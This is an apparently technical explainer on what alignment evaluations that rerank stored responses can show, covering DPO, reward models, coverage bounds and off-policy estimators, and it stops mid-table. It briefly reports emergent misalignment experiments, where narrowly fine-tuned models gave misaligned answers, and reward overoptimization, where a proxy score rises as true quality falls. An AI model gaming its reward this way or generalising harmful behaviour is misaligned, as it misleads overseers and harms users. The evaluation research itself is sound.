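# What can be concluded from alignment evaluations that rerank fixed responses

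## How an alignment method is evaluated without generating new text

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent text so that its answers fit what people want. An alignment evaluation measures how well the adjustment worked. The direct way is to put questions to the adjusted model and judge its answers. Many studies take a less demanding approach and use the new method to rank, reweight or choose from existing responses, then report how much better the favoured ones are. These responses form a *fixed response set*, which another model or a person wrote before the evaluation began, often with two responses per prompt. Using a score to order them or choose among them is called *reranking*.

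A reranking study reports an improvement in the choice among existing texts. A model that writes its own text may not improve as much, or at all.

### Preference training in brief

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and is called a *policy* when described this way. The model before alignment training is the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

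The raw material is usually the preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. The label comes from a person or from a *judge*, a second language model with instructions to compare. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the classic recipe. Developers train a model that can follow instructions, collect preference pairs and fit a *reward model* to them, then optimise the first model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. A reward model gives a response a single number, $r(x, y)$. The standard version, named after Bradley and Terry, ties these numbers to preferences through

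$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between two scores matters.

The reinforcement learning step then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of responses that the policy generates. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for quality. With enough optimization, its score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a policy on its own scored responses.

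This problem has a known solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, makes the probabilities add to one. Their method, DPO, turns the formula round and treats $\hat{r} = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. It fits the policy directly to stored pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ by minimising

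$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_w) - \hat{r}(x,y_l)\big).$$

DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy writes nothing during training.

Reranking seems like a natural test because it resembles the solution on a small scale. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes the common pipeline as fitting a reward model, then using it to reweight a fixed reference policy. Reranking a stored pair reweights only two responses, whereas $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could write.

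### Five designs and what each one measures

Write $q(x, y)$ for the quality of a response, however a study defines it.

The simplest design has a reward model score stored pairs of responses and counts how often the preferred response gets the higher score. This frequency is the reward model's *ranking accuracy*, the probability that $r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l)$ over the benchmark's pairs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compiled 16,038 such pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Twenty models wrote the responses. The calculation doesn't involve a policy, so an accuracy of 75% would describe only how the reward model ranks text from those twenty models.

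A policy can also rank responses, since it assigns them probabilities. The ranking accuracy of a policy's likelihoods is how often $\pi$ gives the preferred response the higher likelihood. Studies sometimes first divide the log-likelihood by the response's length or subtract the reference policy's log-likelihood. This accuracy only compares two responses, and the model may be very unlikely to generate either, so it doesn't measure behaviour even though the model under test does the scoring. Lambert notes that DPO-style training often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, but lowers the rejected one's more. This improves the ranking while moving probability to text outside the pair.

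Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, measured likelihoods and behaviour in the same models. To study how bad behaviour spreads from narrow training to unrelated questions, they fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. For each stored pair of responses, they calculated a margin by subtracting the aligned response's average log-likelihood per token from the misaligned response's. They warn that their measure, the change in this margin after fine-tuning, "does not directly estimate generated misalignment". On nine test prompts, the mean margins were −0.009, 0.013 and −0.022 for the medical, financial and sports models. All three were practically zero, and the two negative ones slightly favoured the aligned response. When the same models generated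 their own responses to those prompts, a judge classed 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7% of them as misaligned. These rates could not have been worked out from the margins, although nine prompts is a very small sample and the medical model had written both responses in every pair.

Reweighting logged responses is more ambitious. Its target is the policy's *value*,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[q(x,y)],$$

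the mean quality of the responses the policy itself would write. The evaluator has graded responses from an older policy $\pi_0$ and multiplies each grade by an *importance weight*. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives the weight as $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$, so a response counts for more if the new policy would write it more often. This is the right quantity. The difficulty moves into the weights, which become unreliable when the two policies write different things. Not every estimator in this family avoids generation, either: Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, draw ungraded responses from the new policy as well, so their method saves human grading rather than sampling.

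In the next design a *selector*, usually a reward model, picks the highest-scoring response from a stored pool $S(x)$, and a *grader* judges the pick. The quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,q\big(x,\ \arg\max_{y \in S(x)} r(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

Frick and colleagues built pools of 32 responses per prompt, all from the same model, on tasks where a program can check the answer. They then plotted how often the selected response was correct as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32. The pool limits this score, since a selector cannot pick a correct answer that is not there. Frick and colleagues also dropped every prompt on which all 32 responses were right or all were wrong. This is sensible because selection cannot change the result on those prompts, but it also raises the average gain. *SQUARE* (Roh, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested a small add-on module for frozen language models. Its main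 experiment was on classification, and it used candidate reranking only as one of several "scope-limited diagnostics".

The full test of an alignment method is to train a policy with it and have that policy generate new responses. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), each aligned model and its unaligned base answer the same 805 instructions from the AlpacaEval test set, and GPT-4.1 mini ranks each pair of anonymised answers. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the trained model's response. It is still narrower than $V(\pi)$, because the models decode greedily, always taking the most probable next token. The test therefore covers only one response per prompt, not the variety that ordinary sampling would produce.

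Best-of-n sampling is intermediate between reranking a stored pool and training a policy. The policy writes n new responses, and the selector keeps the one it scores highest. Because the responses are new, the result applies to a system a company could deploy, the policy with the selector attached. But, as Lambert stresses, the procedure leaves the model unchanged. A stored pool can stand in for best-of-n if it was sampled from the same policy at the same settings, but not if it came from another model.

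### A gain of 0.20 on two responses

Suppose a prompt has two stored responses, one of quality 0.8 and one of quality 0.3. Before the method is applied, each has a weight of 0.5, and the mean quality is 0.55. The method raises the weight on the better response to 0.9. The mean becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and the study reports a gain of 0.20.

That gain of 0.2 is the weight that moved, 0.4, multiplied by the difference in quality between the responses, 0.5. The method produced the shift in weight, but whoever assembled the pair determined the difference in quality. If the responses had been of quality 0.6 and 0.5, the same shift would have gained 0.04.

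The 0.20 means that drawing one of these two responses to this prompt by the method's weights, instead of by a coin flip, raises the expected score by 0.20 on the scale that produced the 0.8 and the 0.3. The starting figure of 0.55 is the expected score from the coin flip, and it describes the old model only if these two responses happen to represent what the old model writes.

Where the 0.9 comes from matters too. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, define a policy's probability within a stored set by dividing its probability for one response by its total for the set:

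$$\pi(y \mid S, x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in S} \pi(y' \mid x)}.$$

A policy that writes the better response with probability 0.009 and the worse one with probability 0.001 gives the better response a weight of 0.9. So does a policy for which the two probabilities are nine in a trillion and one in a trillion. The first policy produces one of the stored responses about once in a hundred attempts, and the second essentially never does. A trained model might instead write a third response, and the 0.20 is compatible with that response having a quality of 0.4, which is worse than the coin flip, or 0.95, which is better than anything in the set.

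### Why researchers work this way

The first reason to score stored responses instead of generating new ones is cost. The final test of a reward model is how well a language model performs after training with it. Frick and colleagues call this test "prohibitively expensive" because every candidate reward model needs its own training run, followed by an evaluation of the trained model. Scoring stored responses avoids both steps. Human grading also costs money. Bhargava and colleagues ask whether people must grade a new dataset each time a model changes, or whether feedback on one model's responses can be used to evaluate another.

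Evaluation on a stored set is also repeatable, so a second laboratory with the same set and scorer should get the same number. Every method gets identical inputs, so one method cannot look better merely because its model happened to sample better responses. But identical inputs may not be neutral if one of the models being compared wrote them, as Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge about their own pairs.

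Using fixed responses is also safer. With a stored pair, a tester can find out whether a model favours a refusal over instructions for building a weapon without having the model write new instructions. Xiang and colleagues describe live evaluation in general as "often costly, risky, and difficult to perform safely".

These are good reasons for using stored responses. None of them is a reason to expect the resulting number to carry over to generation.

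### Objective mismatch

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and then plans with those predictions. The predictor is trained for accuracy, but a more accurate predictor does not necessarily lead to better plans. Researchers in that field named this problem *objective mismatch*. In 2023, *The Alignment Ceiling*, by Lambert and Calandra, applied the term to preference training, where a mismatch can arise between the reward model, the policy and the evaluation. Developers try to raise a separate score for each and assume that the scores rise together, an assumption Lambert and Calandra called unproven.

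They observed, for instance, that reward models in practice often reach at most 60–75% accuracy on held-out preferences, and they suggested looking for sources of mismatch in the preferences the models get wrong. They argued that DPO makes the link between reward model and policy less of a problem, because one network now serves as both, but that choosing preference data and evaluations remains as difficult as before. Their position paper drew on existing literature and reported no new training runs, so it established that the links needed measuring but not how strong they were. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) raises the same concern under the name "proxy gap", meaning the distance between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the policy it produces.

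### Coverage, independence and transfer

Three questions organise the evidence on what a reranking result can establish.

*Coverage* is the extent to which the stored responses include what the new policy would say. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, lists things that stored pairs cannot in general reveal: how often a model asks for clarification instead of answering, how it trades one principle against another in its own words, and anything in a longer conversation that depends on the model's own earlier replies. For example, if the model would have responded to a vague request with a clarifying question, two stored answers to that request do not show this.

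*Independence of the grader* means that the score used to judge the chosen response is separate from the score used to choose it. If the same reward model chooses and grades the response, or if the selector and grader share errors, some of the selector's mistakes are counted as quality, which is called *evaluation leakage*. In the two-response example, the entire gain of 0.20 depends on how the values 0.8 and 0.3 were obtained.

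*Transfer to generation* is whether the gain reappears, and at what size, when a policy trained with the method generates its own responses. Good coverage and an independent grader make transfer more plausible but don't establish it, because training can shift probability onto responses that no selector or grader has scored. Testing for transfer requires training a model and sampling new responses from it.

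## Proofs about what a fixed set of responses can reveal

Of these three questions, coverage is the one that a proof can partly settle. Razeghi treats it as a comparison between two averages of the same loss. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be a loss between 0 and $L$, for example 1 for a response that breaks a rule and 0 for one that doesn't. Prompts follow a distribution $\rho$, and the stored responses come from a fixed distribution $q$. The *on-policy risk* is the average loss of what the policy writes, and the *off-policy risk* is the average loss of what is in the store:

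$$R_{\text{on}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[\ell(x,y)], \qquad R_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}[\ell(x,y)].$$

How far apart can they be? That depends on the *total variation distance* between the two response distributions,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |\pi(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x)|,$$

averaged over prompts. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $\pi$ and $q$ give to any one set of responses. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions that never produce the same response have a distance of 1. Razeghi proves that the two risks differ by at most $2L \cdot \mathrm{TV}$.

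The bound is true but twice as loose as it needs to be. The 2 belongs to losses that run from $-L$ to $L$, a case Razeghi also treats. If the loss is 0 or 1, the gap between the risks is just the difference between two probabilities of the same set, the bad responses, and total variation is by definition the largest such difference. So for any loss between 0 and $L$,

$$|R_{\text{on}}(\pi) - R_{\text{off}}| \le L \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\pi, q).$$

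With the extra factor, the bound already exceeds $L$, and so rules nothing out, once the distance passes 0.5.

Razeghi writes the off-policy risk as a function of the model's parameters, but the parameters don't appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so the risk as written is the same for every model. An alignment method can change the result only through the weights or ranks it gives the stored responses. The distance that matters for a reranking study is therefore the one between the policy and those weights.

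### How much probability the stored responses carry

Let $m$ be the total probability that the policy gives to the stored responses for some prompt. A reweighting, whatever method produced it, gives those same responses a total of 1, because it has nowhere else to put its weight. The two distributions therefore disagree by $1-m$ about the stored set, and

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, w) \ge 1 - m \quad \text{for every reweighting } w.$$

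Dividing the policy's probabilities by their total, as Bhargava and colleagues do, reaches exactly $1-m$, so no choice of weights gets closer. With those weights the policy's value on the prompt splits into

$$V(\pi) = m\,V_{\text{stored}} + (1-m)\,V_{\text{elsewhere}},$$

where the study reports $V_{\text{stored}}$ and $V_{\text{elsewhere}}$ is the mean quality of everything else the policy would write.

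For the earlier pair, with qualities 0.8 and 0.3, and the policy that writes them with probabilities 0.009 and 0.001, $m$ is 0.01 and the reweighted score is 0.75. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the policy's true value can lie anywhere between 0.0075 and 0.9975.

Even $m = 0.01$ is optimistic for long responses. Suppose a response is 100 tokens long and the policy is fairly confident, giving each token a probability of 0.5. The whole response then has probability $0.5^{100}$, or about 8 in $10^{31}$. With two such responses, the total variation distance is so close to 1 that the guarantee provides little more than what was known before scoring, that the error is no larger than the full range of the loss. Storing more responses hardly helps, since raising $m$ to 0.01 would take more than $10^{28}$ of them. But if a policy can only reply A, B, C or D, storing all four replies gives $m = 1$, and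 weighting them by the policy's own probabilities gives its exact value.

This argument covers any set of responses, however someone chose them, so it needs a qualification for random samples. A thousand responses sampled from the policy itself also carry almost no total probability, but their average quality is a good estimate of $V(\pi)$ because they were drawn at random, as in a poll of a thousand voters. A sample from a different policy needs importance weights to correct for the difference. This sampling argument doesn't apply to a pair that someone picked to contain one good and one bad answer.

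### Two policies with the same scores and opposite behaviour

A parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child, without mentioning the child's age or weight. The fixed set contains a cautious general answer and a careless one. Policies A and B both assign probability 0.009 to the cautious answer and 0.001 to the careless one. With the remaining probability of 0.99, policy A asks for the child's age and weight, while policy B makes up a dose.

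Both policies rank the pair correctly, by the same margin. If the stored answers have qualities of 0.8 and 0.3, as before, both policies get a reweighted score of 0.75. But if the clarifying question has a quality of 0.95 and the invented dose 0.05, the policies' actual values are 0.948 and 0.057. No loss or other statistic computed only from the pair's likelihoods can distinguish the policies, because those likelihoods are identical. An evaluator could learn from them at most that each policy gives some other response 99% of the time.

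This is why Razeghi lists clarifying questions among the things stored pairs cannot reveal. Stored pairs cannot reveal refusal rates either, because a stored refusal gives the probability of only that wording, and a model can refuse in thousands of ways. In conversations, even the bound stops applying, because it assumes that the policy receives the same prompts as those in the store, and the second prompt in a conversation contains the model's own first reply. After Policy A's reply, the user is typing in a child's weight, while after Policy B's, the user may be measuring out a spoonful. A stored transcript continues from another model's reply.

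*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible responses and one stored preference pair. The reference policy gives the two stored responses a probability of 0.5 each and gives the third zero. If a trained policy gives the preferred response probability $a$ and the rejected one $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is minimized when $b = 0$. A policy that always writes the preferred response therefore gets the same perfect loss as one that writes it 10% of the time and the unseen third response 90% of the time. *C2-DPO* (2025) makes the related observation that the probabilities of both stored responses can fall towards zero while the loss stays at its optimum.

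Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved a more general result, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. A policy then reaches the best possible DPO loss if the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and each preferred response keeps some probability, however tiny. Nearly all the probability can go to text that never appeared in the data. The penalty strength $\beta$ slows the approach to this limit but doesn't change which policies reach the best possible loss.

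The problem can occur in neural networks, which share parameters across responses, as well as in lookup tables, which have a separate parameter for each response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes training on a single prompt with one-token responses, where the preferred token became less likely even as the loss fell. When the two stored tokens were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one. This setup is very different from ordinary chat, but it shows that shared parameters alone don't prevent the failure.

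*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the indeterminacy to a simplification in DPO's regularizer, the part of the loss that restrains the policy. The full regularizer includes responses outside the pair, and restoring it pins unseen responses to a baseline. But the full version has to run over every response with nonzero probability, which is impossible for real text, so the method approximates it.

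### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that, given preference data alone, the only sound evaluation of a model is a form of win rate. This would replace scores on stored pairs, which can be badly wrong.

The theorem rests on two conditions. Suppose the model always gives one response and its opponent always gives another. The evaluation should then rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response. The other condition is about frequency. If a model behaves like one system 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score should be the same 30/70 mixture of their scores, and likewise for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. Only one family of measures satisfies both:

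$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\big[h\big(P(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the opponent and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. Leaving the probability unchanged gives ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy on stored pairs fails the frequency condition, since a pair counts the same however rarely the model would write either response.

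DPO's loss also fails, because a policy can learn to rank a pair better while moving most of its probability to a worse response outside the pair. Policies A and B illustrate this problem for stored data, and Zhang and Ranganath show that it applies even when the starting model wrote the pairs.

Their more surprising example removes the coverage problem by computing the loss over fresh responses from both the policy and the starting model, and it uses exact preference probabilities. Of three responses, people prefer $a$ to $b$ 90% of the time and $b$ to $c$ 60% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model implies that they prefer $a$ to $c$ 93% of the time.

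| Policy | Probability of $a$, $b$, $c$ | DPO loss | Win rate against start | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Policy Q | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Policy P | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

A training run that went from Q to P would improve its loss but reduce its win rate, and it would end slightly further from the starting model. (Zhang and Ranganath report 0.70 for Q's win rate, but their probabilities give 0.708.) This is partly because of how the loss treats $b$ and $c$. Measured against the starting model, Q's probabilities imply that $b$ beats $c$ 97% of the time, which exaggerates a true preference, while P's imply 15%, which reverses it. Yet the loss on that comparison is higher for Q. The DPO loss measures how well a policy's probability ratios reproduce the preference percentages, not how good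 its responses are.

The example is meant to disprove a general rule, and its gap is small, about one and a half percentage points. The theorem also depends on its frequency condition. Someone who cares about the worst response in a million has good reason to reject a measure that averages, and someone with an answer key has more information than preferences provide. The theorem is compatible with using average reward, $V(\pi)$, which belongs to the same family under the Bradley–Terry model. It doesn't determine which training method to use. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on a reward model optimized a form of win rate but fell well short of the win rates expected from its objective. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of the optimization.

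### When the real gap can be small

These results cover the worst case. The total variation bound holds for every possible loss, including one that applies only to particular strings, and policies A and B differ by design. Rankings may reveal more about what real policies generate, and training experiments have measured how ranking and generation compare. Theory also gives two good reasons for hope, each of which depends on its own assumption.

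One possible assumption is that similar responses tend to be of similar quality. "Canberra is the capital" and "The capital is Canberra" are different strings, so total variation counts them as entirely different, even though a grade for one applies equally well to the other. Suppose that two responses at distance $d$ differ in quality by at most $Kd$. Then the gap in average quality between the policy and the stored set is at most $K$ times the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, which is small if they differ mainly in phrasing.

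*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example in which two numbers describe each response and quality is a weighted sum of them. Stored responses with descriptions (1, 0) and (½, ½) have qualities of 10 and 5.5. These determine both weights, so an unseen response at (0, 1) must have quality 1. The accompanying simulation used 100 responses, each with 16 features, and preference data on only 50 of the responses. DPO and a reinforcement learning method both raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. A second simulation removed the shared features, so a grade for one response carried no information about any other. In that simulation, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of whether they were good.

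Theory also requires less of the data when responses share features. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) measure coverage by whether the stored responses vary along the same features as the target policy's, which can be far easier to satisfy than matching the probabilities of whole responses. They prove that a learner restricted to pairs from the initial policy still needs, in the worst case, a number of pairs proportional to the coverage figure divided by the square of the tolerated error. If the learner instead collects fresh pairs as it improves, the number grows only with the logarithm of the inverse error. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, these factors are 10,000 and about 5. These results are about learning a policy, but grading one from fixed responses is limited by the same shortage of information.

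Relying on smoothness requires a measure of similarity that tracks quality and a stored response similar to whatever the policy writes. "Give 5 ml" and "give 50 ml" differ by one character but can differ greatly in quality. In the medicine example, no stored answer resembles a clarifying question, so smoothness can't be used to estimate how good one would be.

The other reason for hope is that the policy may have stayed close to whatever wrote the stored responses. If the total variation distance between them is 0.05, any failure rate can differ by at most five percentage points. But a policy must change very little to stay this close. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a KL divergence of 0.02 guarantees a distance of at most 0.1, and by a KL of 2 the inequality gives no useful bound. The summarization models in *The Importance of Online Data* ended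 training with a KL divergence between 27 and 69 from their reference policy. Small changes multiply over a long response. If a policy raises the probability of each of 100 tokens from 0.5 to 0.6, the response becomes about 80 million times as likely.

A more forgiving theorem uses the correlation between the selector and true quality. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers a proxy reward whose correlation with true reward is $c$ on the reference policy's own responses. Let $G$ be the trained policy's gain in true reward over the reference and $\tilde{G}$ its gain in proxy reward, both in standard deviations. If the trained policy never writes anything the reference couldn't, then

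$$G \ge \frac{1}{c}\Big(\tilde{G} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right].$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.8 and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true gain is at least 0.25. If $\chi^2$ doubles, the lower bound falls below zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. Since $\chi^2$ is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$, a policy at a KL of 27 would need a proxy gain of more than 400,000 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee an improvement.

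Such a policy may still have improved, but its closeness to the reference policy can't be the reason to believe so. Staying close does seem to help in practice. In the language-model experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, which used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true reward, the reference policy scored 16.37. Training on the proxy with no restraint lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a $\chi^2$ penalty raised it to 16.94.

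An evaluator can check whether a given policy is close enough, but which check is possible depends on who wrote the stored responses. *The Importance of Online Data* stresses that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is an average over the trained policy's responses. Estimating it therefore requires generating text, as does measuring $\tilde{G}$. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, is an average over the reference policy's responses. If the reference policy wrote the stored responses, an evaluator with access to both models' likelihoods can estimate this divergence without generating any text, and Pinsker's inequality also applies to it.

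## Benchmarks of estimators that reweight logged responses

A chatbot company's logs are better data than hand-picked pairs because they hold a random sample of what an older model, the *logging policy* $\pi_0$, wrote in response to real prompts. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates a new policy's value $V(\pi)$ from graded logs like these. Its standard tools come from fields such as advertising and web search, where a policy chooses among a limited number of items.

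### Four estimators on a small example

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a cautious one of quality 0.8 and a careless one of quality 0.3. The logging policy gives the cautious answer 80% of the time and the new policy gives it 40% of the time. The new policy's value is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. The evaluator has to recover that value from 100 logged responses, 80 cautious and 20 careless, whose average quality is 0.70.

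Importance weighting multiplies each logged grade $q_i$ by the importance weight $W_i = \pi(y_i \mid x_i)/\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)$ and averages:

$$\hat V_{\text{IW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n W_i\, q_i.$$

A cautious answer has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a careless one has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimate is (80 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 20 × 3 × 0.3)/100 = 0.50, which matches the new policy's true average score. Averaged over many logs, the estimator is exactly right if the probabilities are correct and the logging policy can produce every response the new policy can.

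An estimate from a single log can still be inaccurate. If both answers had quality 0.8 and the log happened to contain 30 careless answers instead of 20, the weights would add up to 125 and the estimate would be 1.0, higher than any grade in the data. The *self-normalised* form divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This gives 0.8 here and always keeps the estimate within the range of the logged grades, but it adds a small bias that shrinks as the log grows.

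The *direct method* fits a predictor of quality, $\hat g(x,y)$, and averages its predictions, without weights, over the new policy's responses. For text, this usually means sampling new responses and having a model score them, so the evaluation no longer uses a fixed response set. Any error the predictor makes on those responses directly affects the estimate.

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from the direct estimate and uses the log to correct it:

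$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{direct}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n W_i\,\big(q_i - \hat g(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

A poor predictor might give both answers 0.7. The direct estimate is then 0.7, but the predictor is 0.1 too low on cautious answers and 0.4 too high on careless ones. The weighted correction is (80 × 0.5 × 0.1 − 20 × 3 × 0.4)/100 = −0.20, which brings the estimate back to 0.50. With a perfect predictor, the errors would average zero, so wrong weights would not bias the estimate. Bhargava and colleagues prove, for rankings by people, that the estimate is unbiased if either the predictor or the weights are right.

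### Why the weights fail on long text

The importance weight of a response is $W = \prod_t \rho_t$, where $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability for token $t$ divided by the logging policy's. If the new policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the logging policy did, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, so that one response can outweigh thousands of responses with weights near 1. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 1/28,500.

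In that example every token pushes the same way, whereas real differences partly cancel. The usual measure of what remains is the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i W_i\big)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2},$$

roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision. The 100 responses in the small example have an ESS of 100²/200 = 50. If each token ratio is 5% up or 5% down at random, responses of 200 tokens leave an ESS of about 61% of the log, which is tolerable. At 20% up or down it is 0.04%, or two responses out of 5,000. The median weight is then about 0.017 although the mean is still 1, because rare, enormous weights hold up the average and most logs contain none of them.

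Xiang and colleagues prove that when nearly all the weights in a log are close to zero, the correction term in doubly robust estimation vanishes and the predictor's error stays in the estimate.

The same problem arises in training, because developers often update a model on responses that a slightly older version wrote. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *VESPO* that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with response length. Some training methods take the $T$-th root of the weight for a response of $T$ tokens, which keeps the weights small but biases the estimate.

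### Thirteen estimators on one set of prompts

*Causal Judge Evaluation*, first published in December 2025, tested these estimators on ordinary chat. It took 5,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena and kept the 4,961 that had usable log-probabilities. Five policies answered every prompt. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The "clone" policy used the same model and prompt with a different random seed, and the "premium" policy was the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The fourth was the 70B model with an unusual system prompt telling it to imagine parallel universes and pick the response that most improved the user's life. The fifth was told to confuse and mislead.

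GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and these scores, rescaled from 0 to 1, served as the ground truth. A much smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored the same responses for about a sixteenth of the price. The aim was to estimate GPT-5's average score for each policy from the cheap scores and a limited number of GPT-5 scores on the logging policy's responses. The cheap scores were *calibrated* by fitting a rising curve that maps them to GPT-5 scores. A second version of the curve also accounted for response length, since judges tend to favour long answers. Each of the 13 estimators ran once for each combination of five log sizes, five shares of GPT-5 labels and 50 random seeds, or 1,250 times in total.

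| Estimator | Needs fresh responses | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | Typical error in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting | no | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| Weighting with stabilised weights | no | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | yes | 78.3% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights, length | yes | 94.1% | 0.026 |
| Direct, uncalibrated judge | yes | 90.9% | 0.083 |
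| Direct, calibrated judge | yes | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Direct, calibrated judge, length | yes | 94.4% | 0.026 |

(The errors leave out the misleading policy. The rankings include it.)

Every method that sampled fresh responses beat every method that only reweighted logged ones. Calibration cannot explain this, because the weighting estimators used calibrated scores, while the uncalibrated direct method averaged GPT-4.1 nano's raw scores over new responses and still ranked 90.9% of pairs correctly. Fresh responses account for most of the increase in ranking accuracy from 47.1% to 94.4%, and calibration with length accounts for the last 3.5 points. Calibration also mattered for estimating the values themselves. The 95% confidence intervals around raw averages contained the true value in none of the 50 seeds, while intervals from a bootstrap that refits the calibration curve each time contained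 it in about 95%.

The doubly robust estimators combined fresh responses with the reweighted logged ones, but did no better than fresh responses alone. Once fresh responses were available, the logged ones were useful only for calibrating the judge.

Self-normalised weighting scored 38.3%, worse than a coin flip, which independent noise would not produce. All 1,250 runs drew on the same 4,961 logged responses, so a few responses with very large weights may have repeatedly produced the same wrong order.

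Two features of the design limit what the 94.4% shows. One of the ten pairs compares the logging policy with its own clone, so there is no difference to detect. More importantly, the benchmark treats GPT-5's judgments as the truth. The cheap judge is a small model from the same developer and received the same scoring instructions, and judges can favour related models. The benchmark shows that a small judge can reproduce GPT-5's ranking of these five policies, but it did not compare either ranking with people's.

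### Coverage, bad probabilities or flat weights

The weights that failed so badly had a very low effective sample size at first. Stabilising them raised it above 80% for every policy, but rankings stayed near chance. *Causal Judge Evaluation* attributes this to poor coverage, which it measures with *target-typicality coverage*. This metric uses each response's average surprisal per token, which measures how improbable the text is under the new policy. Coverage is the share of logged responses that fall below a surprisal threshold, set so that 90% of the new policy's own responses fall below it.

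| New policy | ESS, raw weights | ESS, stabilised | Target-typicality coverage | Reported error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
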